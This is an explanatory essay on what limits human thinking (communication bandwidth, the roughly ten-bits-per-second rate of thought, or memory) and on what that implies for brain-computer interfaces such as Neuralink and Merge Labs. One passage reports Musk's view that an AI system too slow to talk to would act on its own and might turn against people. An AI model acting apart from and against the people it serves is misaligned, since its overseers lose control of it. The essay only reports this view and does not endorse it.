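# Bandwidth or memory: what limits human thinking, and what that means for joining people to machines

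## What it means for one part of thinking to be the limit

People take in and give out information slowly compared with computers, keep only a few things in mind at once, and are slow to learn new facts. Psychologists, neuroscientists and engineers disagree about which of these limits holds back human performance. The disagreement now matters in practice because Neuralink and other companies are building brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that turn brain activity into commands, or deliver signals to the brain, without using muscles or sense organs. Some backers hope these devices will let people exchange information with AI systems much faster. How much that would help depends on what slows people down now.

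Suppose an analyst is directing an AI system to merge three years of sales records and draft a report on them. She reads what the system has produced, remembers what her client asked for, decides what should happen next, types an instruction, and then reads again. If an engineer offered to speed up one of these steps, the right choice would depend on how long each step takes, whether the steps overlap, and whether slowness is the problem at all. Typing is therefore not necessarily the right choice, even though it is the obvious one because fingers are visibly slow.

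### Bits, entropy and information rates

The usual unit for comparing people with machines is the bit, which is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. It comes from the engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon, whose *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages, ignoring its meaning.

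Suppose the analyst answers the system by pressing one of eight keys, all equally likely. An onlooker could identify the key with three yes-or-no questions, cutting the candidates from eight to four, then two, then one. Each press therefore carries 3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 8.

Now suppose she has habits. She presses one key half of the time, another a quarter of the time, a third one time in eight, a fourth one time in sixteen, and each of the remaining four one time in sixty-four. The onlooker does better by asking about the favourite first, and on average needs fewer questions. Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to say which of several possible messages or actions occurred, given their probabilities. Shannon's formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, so a key with probability p contributes p × log₂(1/p):

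½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + 1/16 × 4 + 4 × (1/64 × 6) = 2 bits

Cover and Thomas use the same odds for a horse race in *Elements of Information Theory*. Each press on the same keyboard now gives the onlooker less information, because the onlooker could already partly guess it. For a given number of keys, entropy is highest when all are equally likely and zero when the outcome is certain. Ordinary writing lies in between. Shannon estimated that the structure of English, measured over stretches of about eight letters, determines roughly half of what people write, so a count of keystrokes overstates how much information a typist conveys.

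An information rate is the entropy of each choice times the number of choices per second. At four presses a second, the analyst produces 12 bits per second in the even case and 8 in the uneven one. Mistakes lower the rate. If she has only two keys, equally likely, and hits the wrong one a tenth of the time, each press conveys about 0.53 bits, not the 0.9 one might expect, because the onlooker doesn't know which presses were wrong and has to doubt every press a little. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (McDonnell, Ikeda and Manton, 2018) gives the formula for this calculation.

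Applying this to a whole person requires deciding what to count. Zheng and Meister (2024) point out in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that bodily movement has no natural entropy, because measuring someone scratching a toe in microns instead of centimetres increases the number of bits. Once a task is specified, only differences that affect its outcome count. In typing, the choice of letter counts, but whether a keystroke lasts 91 or 92 milliseconds does not, because the same letter appears on the page. Behavioural throughput, in this sense, is always specific to a task. It is the number of bits per second by which a person's actions determine the task's outcome, leaving out all other variation.

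It also doesn't measure importance. When the analyst approves or rejects a plan, she supplies at most one bit, whether the plan renames a file or moves the firm's savings. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of thirty legal moves conveys fewer than five bits, however much thinking went into the choice. McDonnell and colleagues warn that engineers designed entropy and related quantities to answer particular questions, and that applying them elsewhere needs its own justification. The review *Information Theory and Cognition* attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that information theory deals with the whole set of possible messages, while people who study cognition usually care about one particular message.

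### Rate, delay and storage

"Fast" can mean a high rate (how much gets through per second) or a short delay (how long any one piece takes to arrive), and a channel can have one without the other. A crate of hard disks sent by post has a high rate but takes days to arrive, while a doorbell has almost no delay but delivers very little information.

Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, measured both delay and information rate in the same people. Eleven volunteers used a joystick to follow a target that moved along a line, more predictably in some conditions than in others. For ten of them, the hand responded to a change in the target after about 230 to 270 milliseconds; for the eleventh, it took about 380. To measure the rate, the experimenters separated the tracking people could do by anticipation from the tracking that required them to process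 unexpected movement. People processed the unexpected movement at 1 to 12 bits per second, and the rate rose as the target became harder to predict. The experimenters estimated each person's delay only once, from the hardest condition, so we can't tell from this experiment whether delay stays constant across conditions. It does show why we can't calculate a rate from a delay alone, for example by assuming that a lag of a quarter of a second means four pieces of information per second.

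The rate someone achieves may be lower than the highest rate they could achieve, which Shannon called capacity. Zheng and Meister give the example of a typist copying a manuscript that consists of one letter repeated endlessly. However fast she types, she conveys no information, because the manuscript contains none. A low measured rate can therefore reflect either an undemanding task or a limit in the person.

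Storage capacity is how much a system can hold, regardless of how quickly anything goes in or comes out. A switch with two positions stores one bit even if nobody touches it for a year. Zheng and Meister put an upper bound on storage in the brain by multiplying the number of synapses (connections between neurons), about 10¹⁴, by an estimated 5 bits each, which gives some 50 terabytes. They call this a vast overestimate. They also calculate that a person who memorised at a champion's pace, day and night, for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. An older estimate by Landauer, which McDonnell and colleagues cite, is that people learn about two bits per second and keep some 240 megabytes over a lifetime. These estimates are rough, and they assume that little enters the brain unnoticed. If they are even roughly right, though, how much people learn is limited by how quickly they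 can take things in rather than by how much room they have.

Discussions of BCIs tend to use "bandwidth" for all of these quantities. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three uses of the word. Engineers often mean interface capacity, which is how much neural signal a device can record or stimulate, given the number and precision of its channels. They may also mean the number of distinct brain states that a computer can tell apart in that signal. The user cares about a third quantity, how quickly she can express something she means or take in something she can use. A device with ten times the electrodes has more interface capacity, but any gain in the user's speed has to be measured.

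### Working memory, declarative memory and attention

Working memory is the few items a person can keep available for use over some seconds. While the analyst reads the draft report, she may be keeping in mind that the March figures are provisional, that the client wants totals in euros, and that she still has to ask about a missing region. If the phone rings, she forgets some of this. Psychologists count working memory in items rather than bits, because what fits into one item depends on what the person already knows. An accountant can hold "gross margin" in mind as one item, while a beginner has to remember its definition piece by piece. A chunk is a group of elements that long-term knowledge lets a person treat as one item.

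Declarative memory is long-term memory for facts and events that a person can state. The analyst knows that the company changed its accounting year in 2024 and that last quarter's report went out with a wrong chart. She was not thinking of either fact a minute ago, but she can recall both when they matter. She also learned to touch-type over a long time, but that skill is not part of declarative memory, since she could not pass it on by describing it. Declarative memory can be limited in three separate ways: how much it holds, how quickly it takes in new facts, and how reliably the right fact comes back when needed. A person might remember a great many facts but learn new ones slowly and often fail to recall the right one.

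Attention is the selection of some information for further processing at the expense of the rest. At a party, most people can follow one speaker through the noise, but they lose the other conversations. Unlike the two kinds of memory, attention doesn't store anything, but it affects what gets stored. If the analyst is checking the report's arithmetic, she may pass over a sentence that contradicts the client's brief, and she then has no memory of the contradiction to act on later. Failures of attention and memory are therefore hard for an observer to tell apart. Laboratory tasks can partly separate them, and *Artificial Stupidity*, an article about the human limits one might build into machines, lists distinct bottlenecks for consciously perceiving something, holding it in mind and acting on it.

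### A test for the binding constraint

One stage of thinking is the limit, or binding constraint, if improving it alone would raise overall performance more than improving any other stage alone. The test is to improve one stage at a time and see how much overall performance rises.

When the stages follow one another and only time matters, the test reduces to a formula that computer designers use. Let f be the share of the total time that goes to one stage, and s the factor by which that stage speeds up. The other stages still take 1 − f of the original time, and the improved one now takes f/s. The old total divided by the new one is

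speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose the analyst needs ten minutes for each round with the AI system, divided as in the table. These times are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same with real ones.

| Step | Minutes | Speed-up of the round if the step takes half the time | Speed-up if the step takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 4 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Deciding | 3 | 1.18 | 1.43 |
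| Remembering and looking things up | 2 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Typing | 1 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

Typing takes 10% of her time. A keyboard ten times as fast would speed up the whole round by a factor of about 1.10, and a perfect implant that put her words on the screen as soon as she chose them would speed it up by a factor of at most about 1.11. Doubling her reading speed would speed it up more than either.

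The share of time each step takes varies greatly between people. Someone with paralysis who picks out letters one at a time may spend 95% of the round on output, so a tenfold faster channel would make the whole round nearly seven times as fast. The same device can make little difference to someone who spends much less of the round on output. The limiting step can also change as other steps get faster. Once the analyst reads twice as fast, reading takes two minutes and deciding takes three, so deciding becomes the step to work on.

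Passing the test does not explain a limit. Zheng and Meister complain that phrases such as "attentional bottleneck" and "limited processing resources" explain little until someone identifies the neural resource that runs short. Their complaint is fair, but researchers can find where a limit lies long before they know which resource causes it.

### Overlapping steps and lost quality

The formula assumes that each step waits for the one before, but steps often overlap. A practised typist, for example, reads ahead while her fingers finish the previous words. In the extreme case, four people would each do one of the analyst's steps and pass the work along, finishing a round every four minutes, the time taken by reading, the slowest step. Faster typing would not shorten that interval. Halving the reading time would cut it to three minutes, the time taken by deciding, which would then be the slowest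 step. Each round would still take eight minutes from start to finish, down from ten, so the rate and the delay would improve by different amounts.

How much one person can overlap her own steps depends partly on which steps they are. Zheng and Meister describe the senses as massively parallel, with a million output fibres leaving each eye, and central processing as strictly serial. In their account, people who face two competing tasks delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. If so, the analyst can type while she reads but cannot weigh two decisions at once.

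Memory is a worse complication, because a shortage of it may not slow a person down. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if it meets six conditions, and the analyst can keep only four in mind. She may approve the plan just as quickly as if she could remember all six, and be wrong. Other tasks are impossible to do mentally at any speed, as multiplying two eight-digit numbers is for most people. They can do it on paper, but using written notes to make up for the shortage of memory takes time. So the test must specify whether performance means time at a given quality, quality in a given time, or the range of tasks a person can do.

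Timing each step can therefore point to the wrong limit. If the analyst spends four minutes reading because she keeps going back to passages she has forgotten, the table counts those minutes as reading, but a speed-reading course would be the wrong remedy. Only changing her memory, or giving her a substitute for it, would reveal the error.

Three views compete over what limits human thinking. Elon Musk, the founder of Neuralink, holds that thought is already fast but the channel between brain and world is too narrow, so a wider channel would let more thought through. Zheng and Meister quote his remark that "we have a bandwidth problem" and answer that thought itself is slow, at about ten bits per second, so a person with a better channel would think at much the same pace. The third view is that memory and attention are the limit, because people can hold only a few items in mind and learn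 facts slowly. If that is right, people would gain most from help in keeping more of a problem in view.

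## The view that the channel between brain and machine is the limit

People were complaining about their poor connection to computers before personal computers existed. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and machines would soon be "coupled together very tightly" and think in ways no brain had managed alone. He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" whose nervous systems do many things in parallel. Computers, he wrote, were fast and accurate but could perform only one or a few simple operations at a time. He judged that input and output lagged furthest behind among the equipment such a partnership needed. Most computers of the day offered little better than an electric typewriter. He wanted a surface on which person and machine could both draw graphs and write equations, and he expected military commanders to need machines that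 recognised speech.

The narrow channel was only one of Licklider's complaints. He imagined a commander using a computer of the time to direct a battle. The commander would formulate the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and get the answer the following week from a calculation that took 47 seconds. Faster typing would hardly shorten that delay. Licklider also logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think. He looked for papers, plotted graphs and converted other people's measurements into comparable form, sometimes spending hours preparing a comparison that took seconds. By the speed-up formula, a machine that did all this preparation instantly would have made his work nearly seven times as fast, even if he typed no faster. He admitted that one man timing himself is weak evidence, but it suggests that he wanted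 a better channel largely so that machines could take over his clerical work.

### Restoring communication and keeping up with AI

Musk thinks the main limit is the channel between brain and machine. In a conversation with the blogger Tim Urban, published in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), he said that people with phones and laptops are already cyborgs, but that everything they exchange with their devices passes through a "tiny straw". Output is worse than input, he said, and has "gone backwards" because people who used to type with ten fingers now type with two thumbs. He expected a direct connection to the brain to improve on this by many orders of magnitude. He also thinks that language loses information, because a speaker compresses a concept into words and the listener makes mistakes in reconstructing it.

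This reasoning supports a modest claim and a strong one, which need different evidence. The modest claim is that a BCI can restore communication, or make it easier, for people who have lost the use of their hands or voice. An accident in 2016 left Noland Arbaugh paralysed from the neck down, and for eight years he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, and Vance, in *The Merge*, writes that it lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Medical aims still come first in the company's public plans. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Elon Musk says Neuralink's brain implants could help people with paralysis*, reports that Musk presents one implant for paralysis and another for blindness.

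The strong claim is that much faster exchange would let people without disabilities keep up with AI. Musk moved from restoring lost abilities to this claim in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced. He wrote that the first users would be people who had lost the use of their limbs, but asked readers to imagine Stephen Hawking communicating "faster than a speed typist or auctioneer". That would be far more than restoration, since few people can talk as fast as an auctioneer. Musk told Urban he wanted such speed because an AI system will act without people if they communicate too slowly. It is "going to go by itself, because it's too slow to talk to", he said, and the more separate it is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. According to MuskWiki, an unofficial compilation of his remarks, he also said that a dramatically higher output rate would help align AI with what people collectively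 want, and he compared someone who communicates very slowly to a tree, since nobody can tell what a tree wants.

A person can tell a machine what she wants without keeping pace with it. A client can tell an architect in ten minutes what kind of house she wants, and the architect may then work for months without her. Communicating faster would help her if she kept running out of time to explain, but not if she hadn't made up her mind.

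Musk's rivals now make similar claims. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced in January that the company was backing Merge Labs, a research company whose founders include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI says that technology becomes more useful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent", and that Merge Labs would connect with the brain "at much higher bandwidth". Merge Labs' own statement, reproduced on Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs* page, calls for increasing bandwidth by several orders of magnitude. Merge Labs hopes to do this without electrodes, by using ultrasound to detect the activity of neurons and adding proteins that make the signal easier to pick up.

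Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* (2026) gives the founders' reasons in more detail. Alex Blania came to think that a device for working with very capable AI was "equally important as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), because it would help people use such AI to imagine and understand more. Another founder, Sumner Norman, thinks that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", so devices that restore lost functions will eventually create new ones. He may be right about the engineering, but a technology that helps people with an impairment won't necessarily help people without one. Glasses, for example, don't help someone who already sees well.

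In its announcement, OpenAI also says it expects AI to interpret what people intend from "limited and noisy signals". The better AI becomes at this, the less a person has to transmit to get the same thing done, which weakens the case for a very wide channel.

### How fast words go in and out

The best evidence for the channel view is the difference between how fast people take in words and how fast they can type them. *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies of silent reading and 77 of reading aloud. In *Learning in Double Time* (Murphy, Hoover and colleagues, 2022), students watched recorded lectures at different speeds, and their comprehension held up at twice the normal speed but fell at two and a half times. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) measured typing on keyboards, and *How Do People Type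 on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) measured it on phones. In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages* (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2018), people entered the same kind of message on a phone by voice and by keyboard.

| Activity | Words per minute | People measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reading, English non-fiction | 238 | 18,573 | Brysbaert |
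| Listening at double speed | About 300, if the lecturer speaks at 150 | 231 students | Murphy and colleagues |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 5,965 | Brysbaert |
| Speaking English messages into a phone | About 150 | A few dozen young adults | Ruan and colleagues |
| Typing on a keyboard | 52 | 168,000 volunteers | Dhakal and colleagues |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 37,000 volunteers | Palin and colleagues |

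People therefore read four to five times as fast as they type on a keyboard, and six to seven times as fast as they type on a phone. The true gap is probably a little wider, because typing researchers count every five characters, including spaces, as a word, and ordinary English words are slightly longer than that. The volunteers in the two typing studies also chose to take an online typing test, so they may well type better than most people.

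These figures agree with Musk on several points. Phone typing is about 30% slower than keyboard typing, which fits his complaint about thumbs. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he says he listens to recordings at one and a half times normal speed, or double when he is paying attention. The students' comprehension began to suffer at about that speed. He also says that a larger vocabulary raises a speaker's "effective bit rate". This is right in Shannon's terms, because a rare word carries more information than a common one, provided the listener knows it.

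The same table shows how much people can gain without surgery. Speaking is about four times as fast as typing on a phone and about three times as fast as typing on a keyboard, and it requires only a microphone and good speech recognition. Composing at reading speed would be about 1.6 times as fast as speaking. Reading is less than ten times as fast as typing, while Musk and Merge Labs talk of gains of several orders of magnitude. Their claims are justified only if thoughts are much richer or quicker than the sentences people read.

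All the typists were also copying sentences that somebody else had written, so the thinking was already done. The figures therefore don't show how quickly people could produce their own sentences if typing didn't slow them down.

### Three premises about thoughts

The advocates seldom set out their argument step by step, but it needs at least these premises:

1. Thoughts exist in the brain in a form that a device could transmit.
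2. They form faster than people can express them.
3. Someone can build a device that carries them.

Musk's example of a thought ready to transmit is a bouquet of flowers, which he told Urban he can picture clearly but would need a lot of words to describe even approximately. But the picture may be less complete than it feels. Someone picturing a bouquet may be unable to say how many stems it has, and if her brain hasn't settled the number, no device can send it. Putting a thought into words can also be part of forming it. The analyst who starts typing an instruction about three years of sales records may find halfway through the sentence that she is slowed by not having decided how to treat refunds, rather than by the typing.

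Sending thoughts from one brain to another faces a further difficulty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brains have no common storage format. Each develops its own way of representing ideas from its own experience, so a device would have to translate between two brains rather than copy from one to the other. Moving a cursor requires much less, because a person who tries to move her hand produces activity in the motor cortex, and a computer can learn which patterns go with which movements. Matching patterns to simple commands is enough for the modest claim, but Urban concedes that it is very far from understanding the brain's language. Musk's "uncompressed" exchange of concepts would require that understanding.

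Many people feel that they think faster than they can put thoughts into words, and Urban builds on that feeling. He compares information to a milkshake, which we drink through a comfortable straw when we think and through a syringe needle when we type. The one number he reports for thinking is 30 bits per second, from a graph by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf, and it is surprisingly low for his argument. Typing at 52 words per minute produces a little over four characters per second, and a character of English carries between one bit and slightly more than two, depending on how much context the estimate includes. Typing therefore conveys between 4 and 10 bits per second, and a device that kept up with Cerf's figure would be three to seven times as fast. That would be a worthwhile gain, but far less than many orders of magnitude. If Zheng and Meister are right that thought runs at about ten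 bits per second, the gain would be even smaller.

In 2017, Urban acknowledged that a million electrodes in the arrays of the time would have been the size of a baseball, and that the brain tends to cover implants in scar tissue. Musk told him that people with no disability could be using the technology in eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well it worked for disabled people. A reporter replied in MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It* that this was not going to happen. By May 2026, according to Swetlitz, Rai and Tong, still only hundreds of people had implants, and regulators had approved a few devices for limited uses. Blania told Core Memory that Merge Labs faces "a lot of scientific risk" and will probably need many years.

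Even if all of this worked, people would only be able to express themselves faster. Whether they could keep up with AI would also depend on how fast they think. When Urban raised this with Musk, Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". That is a reasonable defence of building better interfaces, but a much weaker claim than that people could keep up with machines that think far faster than they do.

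### Bostrom's objection about making sense of the input

Bostrom doubts that a wider channel into the brain would achieve much. The retina already sends nearly ten million bits per second, he writes, and a large visual cortex specialises in interpreting them, so nobody needs a cable in the head to use the internet. More input "would do little to increase the rate at which we think and learn" unless the neural machinery for making sense of it improved too. For example, a reader can see two whole pages of a book at once but still needs a few minutes to understand them.

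Some participants in an online reading group on the book questioned whether making sense of the data is the slow part, and suggested that it might be easier if the data arrived in another form. There was doubt about this too, because a fact that suddenly appears in one's head might be much like a fact that someone reads aloud. One participant agreed with Bostrom from experience. He said that a few paragraphs on an unsettled subject could set off so many trains of thought that he had to stop reading and go for a walk, and he reckoned that he could spend fifty years working through what he had already learned.

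Their best answer was that Bostrom had considered input, where the channel is already wide. The visual system takes in orders of magnitude more data than people can put out by typing, writing or drawing, so a BCI has more to offer for output. Musk also complains mainly about output, and the answer doesn't refute Bostrom's point about input. But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because it sets the raw signal from the eye against letters that a typist has chosen. Most of the eye's ten million bits per second make no difference to anything the person does. When both directions are counted in words, the gap is a factor of four to seven, as the table shows.

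Participants also reported that reading and typing faster had helped them, and took this as a sign that their brains could handle more than their usual pace. Their reports are fair evidence that typing slowed them down somewhat, but don't show that it was their main limit. The analyst who spends one minute in ten typing would also notice and enjoy a faster keyboard, but it would save her at most that one minute.

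### What a bonobo could do with an implant

In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), the neurologist Mijail Serruya argues that extra channels will not by themselves make people more capable. Bonobos, he says, have effectively the same input and output as humans, with eyes and ears that work at similar rates, hands that move in similar ways and vocal tracts that can make a similar range of sounds. He attributes the difference to the human brain, which has a more elaborate prefrontal cortex, circuits for language and larger versions of several other structures. He writes that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." He adds that the timing of nerve cells, eye movements and the pathway from the brain to the spinal cord sets the pace of the whole system, so a new connection would be like adding sockets to a computer without changing its processor.

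The comparison with the bonobo keeps the channels roughly equal, varies the brain, and finds an enormous difference in ability, so good channels are not enough. To test whether channels ever limit humans, we would have to keep the brain the same and vary the channel, which injuries come close to doing. Arbaugh was the same man after his accident, but he could no longer text or play video games as he used to, and the implant restored some of that ability. The channel was plainly a limit for him. Neither case shows what a wider channel would do for someone whose hands and voice work normally.

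Serruya's claim that humans and bonobos have the same channels also holds only for the organs. People speak about 150 words per minute and bonobos don't speak at all, even though their vocal tracts could make similar sounds. How much information gets through depends on the brain using the channel, which if anything strengthens his case against counting electrodes.

It is less clear that Serruya has answered Musk, who does not expect the connection itself to make anyone cleverer. In Musk's plan, the extra ability comes from the AI system, which would work as a further layer of the person's own mind. Serruya's alternative is an artificial substrate with brain-like circuits that develops alongside the host brain, and this would presumably also need a rich connection to the brain. A bonobo linked to a capable AI system still could not ask it to merge three years of sales records, because the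 animal could not form the request. The analyst can form it, and a wider channel would help her to the extent that she has the request ready before she finishes typing it.

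## The view that thought itself runs at about ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, neurobiologists at the California Institute of Technology, think that the analyst's requests don't take shape in her mind much faster than she can type them. If they did, a wider channel would speed her up a great deal. For their paper, which the journal *Neuron* published in December 2024, they collected existing timed performances from psychology laboratories, memory contests and video games, calculated the behavioural throughput of each, and repeatedly got figures near ten bits per second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with them both, Zheng says that the first few estimates did not convince her, but she then found much the same small number almost everywhere she looked.

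They introduce the method with the game of Twenty Questions. One player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with twenty yes-or-no questions. If the guesser usually wins, the first player is choosing among roughly a million things (2²⁰), a choice that carries 20 bits of information. Choosing takes a few seconds, so the rate is ten bits per second or less. This is only an illustration, since nobody timed the players.

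### Four calculations

The typing calculation assumes an advanced typist who copies 120 words per minute, more than twice the average of 52 that Dhakal and colleagues measured. A word counts as five characters, and each character as one bit, the lower of the estimates for English:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Zheng and Meister support the figure of one bit per letter by noting that expert typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, so the typists must be relying on the predictability of English. But a random letter carries 4.7 bits, so a typist could slow to two letters a second and still convey over nine bits a second.

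To test whether finger movement limits the typist, Zheng and Meister first look at speech, which uses muscles that evolved for communication. A comfortable pace for a recorded lecture is 160 words per minute, or 13 bits per second, only a third more than the typist's rate. They then look for tasks in which people take in information while hardly moving.

One is solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The competitor studies the scrambled cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. When Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, he spent about 5.5 of them studying. A cube has some 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements (the preprint misprints the exponent as 16), or about 2⁶⁵, so he needed 65 bits to know which one he was holding:

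65 bits ÷ 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s

The solver spent the remaining 7.3 seconds turning the cube, a rate of about 9 bits per second. Competitors tend to split their time about evenly between studying the cube and turning it. If the hands were the main limit, studying should take far less time than turning.

Cherry also had to remember what he saw, so he may have been limited by how fast he could memorise the cube rather than by how fast he could perceive it. Zheng and Meister raise this problem themselves and turn to contests that require people to remember for longer. In Speed Cards, contestants study a shuffled deck and start recalling its order five minutes after they first saw it. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the record holder in 2018 studied it for 12.74 seconds:

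226 bits ÷ 12.74 s ≈ 17.7 bits/s

In 5 Minute Binary, contestants study pages of ones and zeros for five minutes and then have fifteen minutes to reproduce them. The record is 1,467 digits, at one bit each:

1,467 bits ÷ 300 s ≈ 4.9 bits/s

The card champion took in information faster than Cherry did, despite the longer wait. This is reasonable evidence that retaining information over minutes doesn't set the pace. It doesn't rule out memory as the limit, because all three contests require people to memorise the information, and the scores can't distinguish slow memorising from slow perception.

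The same arithmetic makes some stories of photographic memory less impressive. The artist Stephen Wiltshire draws whole cities after a helicopter ride. If he could place 1,000 buildings correctly after 45 minutes in the air, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have taken in about 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second.

### Rates from five to fifty bits a second

Zheng and Meister's table has eight further entries.

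| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | About 5 | Number of possible lamps and reaction time |
| Playing Tetris | About 7 | Possible placements of a piece and pieces per second |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 | One bit per action |
| Moving the arm between targets | 10–12 | Distance, target width and time |
| Listening to English | About 13 | 160 words per minute |
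| Reading English | 28–45 | Seven to nine letters per fixation of the eye |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 | Speech rate times information density |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 | Objects named after a half-second display |

The full range is therefore 4.9 to 50 bits per second, a factor of ten. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives a range of about 5 to 20, which leaves out the last three rows.

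Those three rows depend heavily on how one counts. The figure of 39 for speech does not account for much of the redundancy in language, and Zheng and Meister accept that the true rate is lower. Their reading rate assumes that each fixation lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in a fresh group of letters. Brysbaert's average reading speed of 238 words per minute comes to only about 20 bits per second if a word again has five characters of one bit each. Their object recognition rate comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw sixteen line drawings for half a second and most could name two. If each name is a choice among a thousand common nouns, it carries ten bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. This counts only the time the drawings were on the screen, and people may have kept identifying them afterwards.

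Zheng and Meister's estimate of 7 bits per second for Tetris looks too low on their own assumptions. They allow 36 placements for a piece, which is 5.2 bits, and say that the best players place three or four pieces a second, which makes 16 to 21 bits per second. For StarCraft they give 10 bits per second in the table but 16.7 in an appendix, where they say a champion makes 1,000 actions per minute at the height of a battle and count one bit for each. Many of those actions repeat the same order, so even one bit each is too high.

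None of this matters much if ten is meant only as an order of magnitude, which is also how Jiang uses it. Zheng and Meister think their estimates are probably right to within a factor of two. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes the ten-bit figure as contested, but the main dispute is over what the figure leaves out rather than the arithmetic.

### The sifting number

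The senses take in far more than people use. Zheng and Meister start with the cones, the light-sensitive cells that people rely on in daylight. The voltage of a cone varies over about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise, so the cell can signal about 100 distinguishable levels. It can change about 20 times per second. By a standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, each cone can transmit

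20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits/s

The 6 million cones in one eye can therefore transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to 10⁹ and divide it by behavioural throughput to get what they call the sifting number:

10⁹ bits/s ÷ 10 bits/s = 10⁸

For every bit that affects what the typist does, her senses could take in a hundred million.

The ratio depends on where one measures the input. If strong stimulation drives each of the million fibres in the optic nerve at 50 impulses per second, and each impulse carries about 2 bits, the nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second. The retina has by then compressed the signal at least tenfold, so the ratio falls to 10⁷. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* cites estimates of about 10⁷ bits per second for the retina's output, close to the figure Bostrom uses. These estimates lower the ratio to 10⁶. The billion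 bits per second is also a capacity, which cones reach only when the light is bright and changes quickly. They would transmit much less during a typical afternoon at a desk.

Even a ratio of a million needs explaining, and comparing people with single neurons makes it more puzzling. A neuron in the cortex fires only a few times per second, but at 2 bits per impulse it can still transmit around ten bits per second, as much as the whole person does. Zheng and Meister found a similar mismatch in flies. They analysed measurements of a tethered fly turning in response to a moving scene and got 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what one neuron in its visual system conveys about the same kind of motion. They add that the experiment measured only one dimension of flight, so a freely moving fly may transmit more information.

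### The laws of Hick and Fitts

Psychologists began to measure people in bits soon after Shannon published his theory. In 1952, W. E. Hick had people watch a set of lamps, between two and ten of them, and press the key that matched whichever lamp lit up. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. When all the lamps are equally likely, the law is usually written as

T = a + b log₂ n

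where T is the reaction time and n the number of alternatives. The constant a covers whatever takes the same time regardless of n, such as detecting the light and moving the finger. The slope b is the extra time for each extra bit. *Interactive Inference* (2025) explains the slope in the same way, as an average time per bit. Going from two lamps to four adds one bit, and so does going from four to eight, so both steps add the same time.

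The inverse of the slope is a rate. If b is 0.2 seconds per bit, a person handles 5 bits per second, which is about what Ray Hyman found when he repeated Hick's experiment with the choices measured in bits. Dividing by the whole reaction time gives a lower rate that varies with the number of choices. If a is also 0.2 seconds, a person with eight lamps handles 3 bits in 0.8 seconds, or 3.75 bits per second, and a person with two lamps handles 1 bit in 0.4 seconds, or 2.5 bits per second. The slope measures only the part of the process that grows with the number of choices, so its inverse is closer to a speed of deciding.

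Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, extended this approach to movement. His law gives the time it takes to move a hand or pointer to a target:

T = a + b log₂(2D/W)

D is the distance to the target and W is its width. The logarithm, which Fitts called the index of difficulty, is in bits. A target 1 centimetre wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of log₂ 32, or 5 bits. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit. The slope b is again time per bit, so a person with a slope of 0.1 seconds per bit moves at 10 bits per second. That person needs an extra tenth of a second for each added bit.

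Fitts's bits come from an analogy in which the distance to a target is the signal and the target's width is the noise that the task tolerates, whereas Hick's bits count real alternatives. Practised people in Fitts's experiments reached 10 to 12 bits per second in four different tasks, but the similarity to the typist's ten bits may be partly a coincidence of how bits are defined. According to *Vision and Reality of Hypertext and Graphical User Interfaces*, both constants in Fitts's law also depend on the device. If so, the slope can't be a measure of thinking speed alone.

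Hick's law suggested that people process information at the same rate whether a task is easy or hard. But practice affects the result, and so does how naturally each response fits its signal. Lam and Zénon also found that the rate rose as their target became less predictable, which seems to contradict a fixed rate. They suggest that people weigh effort against results and work harder when it will improve their performance. If so, some low rates reflect how hard people were trying.

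### Doing one thing at a time

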